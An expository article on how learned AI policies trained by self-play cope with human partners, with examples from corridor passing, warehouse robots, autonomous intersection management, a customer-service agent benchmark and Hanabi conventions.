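# Deploying AI systems that must work alongside unpredictable human behaviour

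## What a learned policy assumes about the agents around it

Driverless cars, delivery robots, game-playing programs and customer-service chatbots all have to act alongside others, whose actions affect how well things go. Engineers usually train such a system rather than writing out by hand what it should do in every case. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes, and a learned policy is one produced by training. A robot in an office corridor, for example, might observe the position and heading of someone coming the other way, then step left, step right or stop. Typically, a training program lets the policy act many times, scores what happens, and adjusts the rule so that actions that led to high scores become more likely.

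The policy needs partners during all those trials. A partner is any other agent, human or machine, whose actions affect the outcome, whether or not it means to cooperate. A driver who cuts in front of a robot taxi is one example. People are slow and expensive training partners, and the cheapest alternative is self-play, in which a policy trains against or alongside copies of itself.

### What training maximises

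J(a, b) is the average score that policy a earns when it acts alongside partner b. If an encounter takes many steps, the score is the sum of the rewards along the way. Training searches for the policy a with the highest average J(a, b) over the partners b in a set T. In self-play the only partner is a itself, so the objective is J(a, a). Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write this objective as J(π¹, π²), with a single learning algorithm choosing both policies.

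These quantities do not depend on any agent outside T. If T contains no person and nothing that behaves like one, J(a, person) may be high or low, and training will not correct it if it is low. A learned policy therefore makes assumptions about other agents through the designer's choice of T, even if it contains no statement about them.

A policy that trained only with machines and then works with people faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The environment can also be new, but Zhang and Liang (2026) point out in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that research on unfamiliar partners has mostly kept the environment familiar.

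The shift does not always do harm, since programs trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) hypothesize that self-play succeeds there because the game is competitive, and they illustrate the idea with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the program plans for the worst and takes a branch where it expects 3 points, then gets 7 when the human opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, it chooses a branch worth 8 if the human plays the best reply, but the human plays something else and both get 1, the worst result available. They then tested the hypothesis in a cooperative cooking game.

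Self-play suits games like chess for a second reason. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. Neither player has to guess which optimal policy the other learned, whereas success in a cooperative task can depend on guessing correctly.

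### Two agents in a corridor

Two agents walk towards each other down a narrow corridor. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and each scores 1. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same side and score 0. An agent can also wait, see which way the other goes and take the free side. Waiting is a little slower, so the score is 0.9. If both wait, they stall and score 0.

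| The system's policy | Partner passes right | Partner passes left | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always pass left | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Self-play scores a policy only on the diagonal of this table, where the policy meets its own copy. Passing right and passing left each score 1 there, and waiting scores 0. So training ends with "always pass right" or "always pass left", and chance determines which. Either one is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both sides follow it.

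Cross-play tests a policy by pairing it with one from a separate training run. If each run settles on right or left by chance, half of the pairs clash and the average score falls from 1 to 0.5. Treutlein and colleagues give almost the same example, in which robots can swerve left, swerve right or slow down, and crash half the time in cross-play. Working well with a partner at the first meeting, without joint training, is called zero-shot coordination, and self-play does not optimize for it. In a game from Hu and colleagues, two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers to score. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. A policy trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself. Strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11, but would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

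Suppose the partners are now people, 70% of whom pass right and 30% left, whatever the system does. Always passing right then scores 0.7, always passing left 0.3, and waiting 0.9. Waiting now scores highest, although it ranked last in self-play. More self-play would not correct that ranking, because J(a, a) is already at its maximum. The score for always passing right equals the share of people who pass right, so it exceeds the score for waiting only when that share is above 90%.

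The result also depends on what the other 30% do. If half of them pass left and half wait, passing right scores 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.835 and waiting scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, because waiting now sometimes ends in a stall. Such stalls happen in practice. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes service robots that roam the computer science building of the University of Texas at Austin, where the most common conflict was a robot and a person stopping in front of each other.

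*Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* (Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues, 2016) reports two values of p, one on each side of the threshold. In a real corridor in France, 81% of people avoided each other on the right; in a virtual copy in Switzerland, more than 95% did. The paper warns against comparing the two directly, since the participants came from different populations. Taken at face value, though, the French figure favours waiting and the Swiss figure favours passing on the right, so avoiding the convention wastes time in a place like the Swiss corridor. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) describes a more serious form of this problem, in which techniques designed to do without specialised conventions fail with partners who use them.

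Both percentages describe people meeting people, however, and people may treat a robot differently. The side preference does not appear when people walk round a stationary obstacle, according to the review *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality*. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual-reality experiment in which walkers dodged to the right 75% of the time for an approaching human figure and 55% for an approaching cylinder. In the paper's own experiment, a real robot drove straight at students in Japan, where pedestrian flows keep to the left. The students went right with an average probability of 0.43, though individuals varied widely. That estimate is rough, because the analysis included only 15 students and the robot never gave way, but it is far below 0.81. A designer who set p from observations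 of people passing people could be badly wrong about people passing a robot.

### What the designer controls

When two robots belong to the same fleet, their designer can choose the policy of each robot's partner. Loading "always pass right" onto both solves the corridor problem. The designer can also give them a shared signal, such as a radio message that both interpret the same way, and can update the whole fleet at once, so that every robot switches from right to left on the same night. The designer can also repeat a test exactly, with the same starting positions and random numbers, to find out whether a change in the policy caused a change in the result.

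When the partner is a person, the designer no longer chooses the partner's policy. A painted arrow or a traffic law influences what people do but doesn't determine it. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) describes such settings as open worlds, where a system has only partial information about the other agents and much less control over them.

People can come to understand a machine's signals, but they may have to be shown what the signals mean first. Machines that train together can settle on signals that make no sense to outsiders. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the newest card was playable. Even a signal borrowed from everyday life can fail. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (Hart, Yedidsion and colleagues, 2018) describes a corridor robot with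 LED turn signals that swerved too late for anyone to react to the movement alone. Robot and participant came into conflict 90% of the time. When participants had first watched the robot signal and turn at the far end of the corridor, the figure dropped to 20%. In the 2019 follow-up by Hart and colleagues, which left out the demonstration, the LEDs led to conflict in 11 out of 11 trials. A virtual head that turned towards the robot's intended lane cut this to 8 out of 16. The groups are small, but the large gap between LEDs and gaze suggests that people read a cue they already use with each other more easily than one they have to learn.

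When an AI system works with people, the two sides cannot be updated simultaneously, because the new version reaches only the system. Gal and Grosz describe a trade-off in which an update can raise a system's average accuracy but lose the trust of people for whom its old predictions worked. Trials also cannot be repeated exactly with the same people, because they remember the last run. *A universal function for capacity of bidirectional pedestrian streams* describes a set of German experiments in which two groups walked through each other in a corridor. They formed lanes in the first run, learned that lanes made crossing easier, and kept forming them in every later run. For this reason, Hart and colleagues sent each participant down a corridor only once, so every further trial needed a new person.

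Designers don't have these controls over every machine partner either, because the advantage comes from controlling both agents. Hu and colleagues consider autonomous cars from several firms that meet in traffic, where no designer can load a policy onto a rival's car.

### Four things that "unpredictable" can mean

People who call human behaviour unpredictable may have any of four things in mind, and each does something different to J(a, b).

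Because people differ, b changes from one encounter to the next. Suppose that 70% of passes in a building go right. Everyone might go right seven times in ten, or seven people in ten might always go right and the other three always left. A robot that always passes right scores 0.7 in either case. A robot that recognises the regulars can score 1 with each of them if their habits are fixed, but recognition doesn't help if everyone mixes left and right. People also want different things from a robot. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* found that some participants preferred a robot that kept well clear of the wall, while others preferred one that followed it.

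An error is an action that goes against the person's own purpose, like stepping left after meaning to step right. Gal and Grosz note that people's actions can be redundant, wrong or arbitrary, which makes it hard for a system to infer their goals. If everyone in the corridor means to keep right but slips one time in twenty, passing right still scores 0.95 and beats waiting. If they slip more than one time in ten, waiting is better. People also correct their errors immediately, and sometimes both sides do so at once and block each other again.

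A sensible action looks random to anyone who cannot see the private goals or information behind it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from the road: a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone, who may or may not know that the car is there, and a driver urgently trying to cross several lanes. People's gaze and movements reveal some of their intentions. In a field study by Hart and colleagues, two researchers walked towards strangers in a busy hallway, sometimes looking the way they meant to go and sometimes the opposite way. There was a conflict, mostly a brush or a hasty sidestep, in 13 of 43 encounters when they looked the way they meant to go and in 36 of 73 when they looked the opposite way. The students in the robot experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues twisted at the waist before they stepped aside, which a robot's camera can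 detect.

A system that reads people's intentions better can still have a conflict of interests with them. J(a, b) is the system's score, and the person has a different one. Dafoe and colleagues place most encounters in a broad middle ground between pure common interest and pure conflict. They mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers who inched forward at junctions. Those drivers did so because they wanted to go first, not because they were making errors.

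Adaptation means that b changes because of a, so the quantity that matters is J(a, b(a)). Statisticians study a version of this called performative prediction, which *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines as prediction that influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a traffic forecast changes where people drive. In such cases, deploying the model causes distribution shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use.

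In the corridor, adaptation can overturn the earlier advice. Suppose 70% of staff pass right before any robot arrives, so the designer installs robots that wait. Staff have no reason to change, so p stays at 0.7 and each new measurement seems to confirm the choice. If the robots had always passed right, staff might have learned this within weeks and p might have risen to 0.95, in which case the bolder policy would have beaten waiting by 0.95 to 0.9. Staff might instead have found the robots rude and complained until somebody removed them. Data from before the installation cannot show which of these would have happened.

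People adapt within a single meeting too. Yamauchi and colleagues had 19 students rate their comfort on a seven-point scale as a robot approached. The average was 6.18 when the robot turned aside at the start and 3.63 when it stopped after the student had begun to turn. Comfort is only part of any sensible score, but the ratings are evidence against treating p as fixed whatever the robot does, and against assuming that a halt hardly inconveniences the other side.

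How much each of these matters depends partly on the person's role. Someone who carries one end of a table while a robot carries the other is a partner in the everyday sense, because they share a task. Someone squeezing past a robot in a corridor is a bystander. The passenger in a robot taxi is a user, whose goal the system serves, and an employee who watches the taxi from a control room and can order it to stop is a supervisor. All of them count as b in J(a, b) because their actions affect the score, but they differ in what they know and what they have agreed to. Gal and Grosz stress that an autonomous vehicle and the drivers and pedestrians around it are not a team, since they share no overall goal. A company can teach its own staff what a turn signal means, but it cannot assume that a visitor has been taught. Roles also change quickly, as when a passenger gets out of the taxi and becomes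 a bystander by crossing in front of it.

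## Choosing how much contact with people the system will have

The surest way to stop people's behaviour from spoiling a policy is to keep people out. A building manager could close one corridor to pedestrians and program every robot to always pass on the right, and each pass would then score 1. The designer wouldn't have to estimate how many people go left, teach visitors what a turn signal means or worry that staff will change their habits. But staff would have to walk round, and the robots' average score doesn't count that extra walk, so a designer who looks only at the score will like the closed corridor more than the staff do.

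The manager could also let people in but restrict what happens when they meet a robot. Painted lines could separate people from robots, a light could stop the robots while someone crosses, and the robots could be limited to rolling at walking pace and stopping. These rules shrink the range of situations the policy must handle, but they waste time when nobody is around and fail when someone ignores them. A robot that mixes freely with people can go wherever they go and needs no lines or lights, but the designer has to train and test it for whatever people do there.

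### Warehouse robots inside and outside the fence

Amazon has used all three arrangements. In many of its warehouses, low wheeled robots carry shelves across a fenced floor to people who stand at the edge and pick out the goods. Central software plans the robots' routes, and the robots read their position from markers on the floor. They don't have to predict how people will move, because nobody normally walks among them. But they can only do jobs that start and finish inside the fence, and somebody has to go in whenever an item falls off a shelf.

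Amazon workers who entered the fenced robot area used to mark out where they would be, so that the software could route robots around them. In 2019 Amazon described a vest that robots can detect from a distance, which lets them avoid the wearer. The robots only have to recognise the vest, not people in general, and this works because Amazon can tell its staff to wear one. In 2022 the company introduced Proteus, a robot that moves carts through areas where employees walk. It can work where a fenced robot cannot go, but it has to sense people and stop when one steps in front of it.

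These robots do different jobs, so comparing their speeds would not show how much contact with people slows them down. A fair test would compare the same job with more and fewer people involved. Researchers have done this in simulation for road junctions.

### A junction that takes reservations

A junction for driverless cars could do without traffic lights, as Dresner and Stone proposed in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004). Each car books its own path across, much as a guest books a hotel room. The fuller version that Dresner and Stone (2008) describe in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* works like this:

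1. As the car approaches, it radios a request to the junction's controller. The request gives its arrival time, speed and size, and how hard it can brake and accelerate.
2. The controller divides the junction into a grid of tiles, 24 by 24 in the main experiments. It simulates the car's path and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment.
3. If no other car holds any of those tiles at those moments, the controller reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it refuses, and the car has to send a new request.
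4. The car may enter only with a reservation, and it must keep to the path and timing that the controller approved.

If two cars need the same tile at the same time, the car that sent its request first gets it. The other car might then book a crossing for half a second later and pass just behind. The cars can come from different manufacturers, because they only need to follow the shared messages and rules. Engineers wrote all the rules by hand, so the results show how human drivers affect a tightly coordinated system, without the complication of training.

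In a simulated junction with three lanes from each direction and only autonomous cars, the average delay rose as high as 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. It was never more than a second above the minimum. Dresner and Stone found that minimum by having the controller grant every request and making the cars unable to detect each other, so that they could drive through one another. Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, describe the reduction in delay compared with traffic lights as orders of magnitude.

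### What human drivers do to the savings

The original design let a car cross the intersection only if it had reserved the tiles on its path. Human drivers cannot make reservations, so they would have waited forever. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) therefore brought back traffic lights. Any car may cross on green, and an autonomous car may also cross on red if it has a reservation.

The controller has no information on whether a human driver is present in a green lane, or whether that driver will turn or go straight. For safety, it blocks every tile that a car from a green lane might use. When all the lanes from one direction are green, those tiles cover so much of the junction that autonomous cars facing red can only turn right.

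Dresner and Stone simulated traffic with 100%, 50% and 10% human drivers and found that average delay fell as the share of human drivers fell. The improvement was mild, and Sharon and Stone attribute it to right turns on red, which the simulation allowed only autonomous cars to make. The advantage may disappear if human drivers are also allowed to turn right on red, as they are in much of the United States. Sharon and Stone conclude that the system offers little or no improvement over traffic lights until more than 90% of cars are autonomous.

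When more than 90% of cars are automated, the controller can use a different schedule that gives a green light to one lane at a time. This blocks far fewer tiles, and the average delay drops sharply. But a human driver has to wait while all the other lanes get their turn. In the simulation with 5% human drivers, they waited much longer than the average car, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights. A designer who looked only at the average delay would not notice this. Dresner and Stone accept the longer waits because the other 95% gain so much.

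Sharon and Stone looked for a design that would help sooner. In their hybrid version, a sensor counts the cars in each lane, and the controller compares the count with the lane's reservation requests. If a lane has more cars than requests, the controller assumes that a human driver is present. It blocks only the paths that start from such lanes. A lost message can make an autonomous car look like a human-driven one, which wastes space but doesn't cause a crash. The sensors can't follow a car from lane to lane, so human drivers can't be allowed to change lanes near the junction.

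With suitable turning rules, autonomous cars waited less even when they made up only 1% of the traffic, but the junction as a whole gained much less. The table shows how many cars crossed a simulated four-way junction in an hour when 600 an hour arrived in each lane.

| Share of autonomous cars | One permitted direction per lane for everyone | Extra turns for autonomous cars only | Some extra turns for everyone |
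|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,989 | 4,983 | 6,242 |
| 1% | 5,013 | 4,993 | 6,239 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 5,075 | 6,309 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 5,804 | 6,514 |

Under the strict turning rules, making half the cars autonomous raised the flow by 8%, while letting all cars turn from more lanes raised it by 25% with no autonomous cars. At this level of traffic, a city that wanted less congestion could start by changing its lane markings to allow turns from more lanes.

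All of these comparisons used traffic lights that run on a fixed timer. In *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, Parks-Young and Sharon (2022) used a tougher baseline of modern lights that stay green for longer when more cars are coming. They simulated three real junctions with recorded traffic levels, and the 2017 hybrid did worse than the modern lights until most of the traffic was autonomous. They then extended the hybrid to work with modern lights by computing the earliest and latest moment at which each green could end and blocking the affected paths for that whole interval. The extended version never increased the total delay, and it reduced the delay by a statistically significant amount once more than 15% of the cars were autonomous.

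Parks-Young and Sharon also disagree with the 2017 advice to give autonomous cars extra turning options while they are still rare. An autonomous car that wants to turn left from the middle lane may have to wait for a reservation, holding up the human drivers behind it. Two such cars facing each other can deadlock. The human driver behind each car might go straight on, so the controller keeps both paths clear by refusing both turns, and neither car moves until the lights change.

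The share of autonomous cars at which the system starts to help has fallen from about 90% to 15%, mainly because the controller now knows more about where the human drivers are. The 15% comes from a simulation in which human drivers always obey traffic law and nobody crosses on foot. Even this goes further than most work in the field. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022) note in *Technical Report* that research on such junctions typically ignores human-driven cars or relies on simplistic simulations.

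### The same support task with and without a customer

In customer service, a phone company could similarly let a chatbot change settings on a customer's phone remotely, or have it tell the customer what to press. *τ²-Bench*, a test by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), runs the same tasks both ways. The chatbot is an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) and has to fix faults such as mobile data that has stopped working. Some tools change the customer's account, and others change a simulated phone, for example by switching off airplane mode.

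In the standard condition, a second language model plays the customer and controls the phone, so the agent has to ask this simulated user to carry out each step on it. In the no-user condition, the agent controls both the account and the phone, and a written ticket describes the fault. A program checks at the end whether the phone works. Both conditions use the same 114 tasks.

On Sierra's *τ²-bench* benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when working with a user, and its o4-mini solved 42%. Those scores were 18 and 25 percentage points lower than without a user, which implies that the models solved about 52% and 67% alone. Sierra's announcement of the benchmark also reports a drop of up to 25 points.

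Some of the drop may occur because agents working alone get a ticket that describes the problem and what counts as success, while agents working with a user have to find this out by asking. The agents also struggled with long tasks when they worked alone. The gap between the conditions shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones, because both scores fell.

The drop was also measured on models from early 2025. OpenAI reported that, with a simulated user, GPT-5 solved 96.7% of the telecom tasks in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 solved 98.7% that December. GPT-5.2 could gain at most 1.3 points by working alone, so better models have almost eliminated the drop from sharing control on these tasks.

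The test measures only part of the difficulty of working with people, because its user is GPT-4.1 with a limited set of phone controls. This simulated user mostly acts when the agent asks it to, and the phone simulation keeps it from reporting settings that don't exist. Reviewers read 50 of the conversations and found mistakes by the simulated user in eight, including three where the mistakes made the task impossible. In a set of airline tasks where the user had no tools to constrain it, they found mistakes in 47 out of 100.

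A real customer might misread the screen, restart the phone without mentioning it or hang up. Barres and colleagues varied the customer's character, and the agents did better with a fairly competent office administrator than with a retired librarian who knew little about phones. They acknowledge, though, that the test does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice. The drop therefore measures the effect of split control and communication, and researchers need real users to measure the effects of other human behaviour.

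### Machines that get in each other's way

The junction and the support tasks both became harder when people, or stand-ins for people, took part. Machines can also disrupt each other, so settings with only machines are not necessarily easy.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. A joint report by the two US market regulators describes a feedback loop between trading programs. One program was selling a very large number of futures contracts, at a pace tied to overall trading volume and with no price limit. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. People were also trading that day, so the case did not involve only machines,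 but nobody had designed these programs to work together.

Machines from a single designer can also clash. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's robotaxis woke the neighbours of a San Francisco car park by honking at one another at night. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, a sensible precaution around careless human drivers. In the car park, however, the other vehicle was usually another Waymo looking for a space. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update. Policies trained by self-play have the opposite problem, because they practise with copies of themselves and are unprepared for people.

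A more dangerous weakness of the reservation system is that cars in the junction have to ignore their sensor readings of other cars, because a planned near miss looks just like an imminent crash. Dresner and Stone switched off the safety measures and made one car stop dead in a junction with six lanes from each direction. More than 70 cars crashed before the collisions slowed. Fewer crashed when 5% of the drivers were human, partly because the simulated human drivers did not enter the junction blindly, although that test also had only a third of the traffic. When the controller could detect the crash and broadcast a warning, the average number of cars involved fell from dozens to one or two.

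Machines that learn at the same time cause a different problem, because each one keeps changing what the others have to learn. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, simulated 22 drivers who choose between a short and a long route every day. If everyone takes the same route, whether short or long, nobody gains by switching. These two outcomes resemble the two passing conventions in the corridor, except that one outcome is worse for everyone.

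When the researchers replaced one human driver with a car that learns its route by trial and error, the car soon found the best choice. With ten cars learning at once, only two of the tested algorithms found it within 8,000 simulated days. The remaining 12 drivers never changed their route here, so the failure came from the learning cars. Some algorithms had difficulty with as few as four learning cars. When the researchers then let human drivers switch routes with a probability of 10%, traffic that had settled on the good outcome could easily shift to the bad one.

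Cities are unlikely to let each car experiment separately for 8,000 days. A company with a large fleet could instead train a single policy offline or assign routes centrally. Psarou and colleagues found that central coordination sped up learning in some cases, but it requires passengers to reveal their destinations. They also doubt offline training would be enough, because existing simulators reproduce people's route choices only roughly.

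### Common design and the absence of people

In a fenced warehouse, one company controls all the machines and no people walk among them. The other cases help separate these two advantages.

AI systems need a common design to agree on signals and right of way. The cars at Dresner and Stone's junction can belong to rival firms and still cross safely because they all follow one protocol. The trading programs and the separately learning cars had no such agreement, and removing the people would not have given them one. Common design also let Waymo silence its whole fleet with one update. But it gives every copy the same weaknesses, as when many of Waymo's cars stopped during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

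Consistent behaviour, often cited as a benefit of working with machines, depends on how the machine is designed. A machine that is still learning can change as much as a person does, but its designer can stop the learning, which nobody can do with a person.

Cars can ignore their own sensors and miss each other by a fraction of a second only when no people are around, because a pedestrian can step into the road without sending the controller a request, and the controller cannot refuse them entry. Keeping people out also makes it possible to repeat a test exactly, and a collision then damages goods and machines without injuring anyone. That may be reason enough to fence people out of a warehouse full of heavy robots.

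At a junction, part of the benefit may be available without excluding anyone. *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Au, Zhang and Stone, 2015) adapts the reservation system to cars that have a human driver and features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a steady distance from the car in front. In simulations, delays fell greatly when most cars had such features.

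## Finding out how people break a learned policy

A learned policy often scores lower in tests with people than with copies of itself. The designer can't tell from the lower score alone what to repair. The policy may rely on signals that only its copies can interpret, or on its partner being quicker than people are. A person's odd move may have led to a situation that didn't occur in training. Someone may also have found a weakness and be exploiting it on purpose.

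Researchers have produced each of these failures in controlled experiments, mostly in games, where they can count the points and replay every move. They have also produced each one without human participants. A failure that another machine can trigger usually comes from narrow training, so a designer can look for it before people use the system.

### Hints that only a copy understands

Hanabi shows the problem of private conventions clearly because its rules let players communicate so little. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards and sees only the partner's. Together they build five piles, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The game ends after three wrong plays.

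A hint is not much use if taken literally, because a player who learns that a card is red still doesn't know whether it fits on the red pile. Players therefore give hints extra meanings, such as "play this one now", and so do policies trained by self-play.

The visible sign that people can break a learned policy is that it scores well with copies of itself but far worse with any other partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) gathered two-player scores from earlier studies. The table shows four of the agents.

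| Agent | With a copy | With unfamiliar machines | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The studies used different conditions, so only large differences between their results are informative. SAD lost 21 of its 24 points in games with no human players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports the same problem for earlier learning agents, which scored barely above zero when the researchers mixed agents from separate training runs. Human unpredictability can't explain those results. Each policy had trained with too few kinds of partner, and any unfamiliar partner would have revealed that weakness.

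People are still a harder test than unfamiliar machines. SAD+AUX did well with the machines but badly with people, so a good cross-play score doesn't show that a policy is ready for the public. Intentional AI, however, did better with people than with a copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that Intentional AI's rules include conventions that people use, and that pairs of people on the site Hanab.live score 17 on average. Other-Play's 15.8 is not far below that, but it comes from a small group who each played one game with the agent, using only two deck arrangements.

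### Equal scores and an unpopular partner

Hu and colleagues designed the Other-Play training method to avoid private conventions, so agents trained with it should have worked well with strangers. Siu and colleagues tested this with 29 adults. Each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order and asked for ratings after every game.

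The difference in score between Other-Play and SmartBot was not statistically significant (p = 0.71). This is weak evidence that the agents were equally good, because there were only 29 players and their results varied a lot. One player scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 over three games with SmartBot. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because people were learning.

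The ratings were much clearer. Players preferred, trusted and understood SmartBot more, and rated it more reliable. They also thought it was the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not support that. They were divided only on mental effort, and comments suggest that some found playing with Other-Play easy because they had given up on it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Three players scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating.

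The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner that has strange habits. They also point out that Other-Play's training assumes a partner who has prepared for strangers in the same way, whereas human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. Some Other-Play agents had also retained a private convention, in which a colour hint means that the partner should discard the fifth card. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that the players found the learned agent unpredictable.

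A score can therefore hide this failure, so testers also have to ask the partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) supports this with a larger sample of 241 people. Some measures from machine-only games were better than the final score at predicting which agents people liked, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other machines. Machine-only tests can thus help predict people's reactions, but they can't replace them.

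### Locating the convention

A score that falls after a change of partner shows that the old partners shared a convention, but doesn't identify the convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses a measure that can locate it. Each time someone plays a card, a program computes the exact probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. A large gap means that players succeed more often than the literal information can explain, most likely because the hints meant something more to them.

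They applied it to 425 games between people on Hanab.live and to agents trained by off-belief learning, a 2021 method that produces a series of agents at increasing levels. A level 1 agent learns to take past actions literally, and agents at each higher level may read more into them. The gap was 1.6 percentage points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people.

Most of the level-5 gap comes from a single convention, that a colour hint means "play this card". If the hint is taken literally, playing the card at once should fail 41% of the time. The level-5 agents did this constantly and failed only 0.8% of the time. People's gap in this situation was almost the same as the agents', so the agents had learned, without training with people, a convention that people also use.

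The difference is that people sometimes hint at one card to tell their partner to play another. Hanabi players call one such move a finesse. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The level-5 agents hardly ever play this way. These figures come from people playing with people and agents playing with agents, but they suggest that an agent paired with a person would probably miss a finesse and not play the intended card.

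Conventions fail here in a second way, because the agent has no private code of its own but doesn't know one that its partner takes for granted. Such partners aren't erratic, since the Hanab.live community publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. A casual player might never use a finesse. Skill doesn't explain the difference either, since the level-5 agents average 24.2 points with each other, while the people in the sample averaged 18.5. Programs trained to imitate the human games kept the common conventions but lost the ones that only people use, so testing an agent with these programs could miss the problem.

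Fukushima and Puphal also measured how much the agents depend on their conventions. Whenever a level-5 agent was about to play a card straight after a colour hint, the researchers removed that move, and the agent took the next best. The average score fell only from 24.1 to 22.1, because the agents played many of the cards a turn later. When the researchers banned every play of a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.8 points. In another experiment, the losses from blocking eight common situations one at a time added up to 0.77 points, but blocking them all together lowered the score by 1.84. A tester who disables one convention at a time will therefore underestimate how much a policy depends on a partner who shares its conventions.

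### A partner who is slower than the plan

A policy can share every convention with its partner and still fail because it expects the partner to play better than they do. The two game trees from Carroll and colleagues illustrate that the other player's mistake can help the policy in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. Two inequalities show why.

Let J(a, b) be a player's score when it follows plan a and the other player follows plan b. In a purely competitive (zero-sum) game, a careful player chooses the plan a\* with the best worst-case score, v. Then J(a\*, b) ≥ v for every opponent b, so an opponent's blunders can never push the score below v. In a game with a shared payoff, the player instead looks for the pair of plans (a\*, b\*) with the highest joint score and carries out its own half. Then J(a\*, b) ≤ J(a\*, b\*) for every partner b, so a partner who departs from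 b\* can lower the score but never raise it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Each round lasts 400 steps. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. On each half they trained a human model, a program that imitates people. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unknown person during tests.

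The agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the unseen human model their scores fell so far that they struggled to match a program that merely imitated people. Training with a small group of learning agents instead of copies didn't solve the problem. Agents that had trained with the first human model did much better.

Part of any such drop is unavoidable, because a team with a weak member scores less. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the human model used in the test. If s is the self-play agent, h the human model and g the agent trained for h, the drop splits into two:

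J(s, s) − J(s, h) = [J(s, s) − J(g, h)] + [J(g, h) − J(s, h)]

The first bracket is roughly the loss caused by the partner's weakness, which even a well-prepared agent would suffer. The second is the loss s suffers because it was prepared for a different partner. Both were positive, and the second was large, so the human model's weakness accounted for only part of the total loss.

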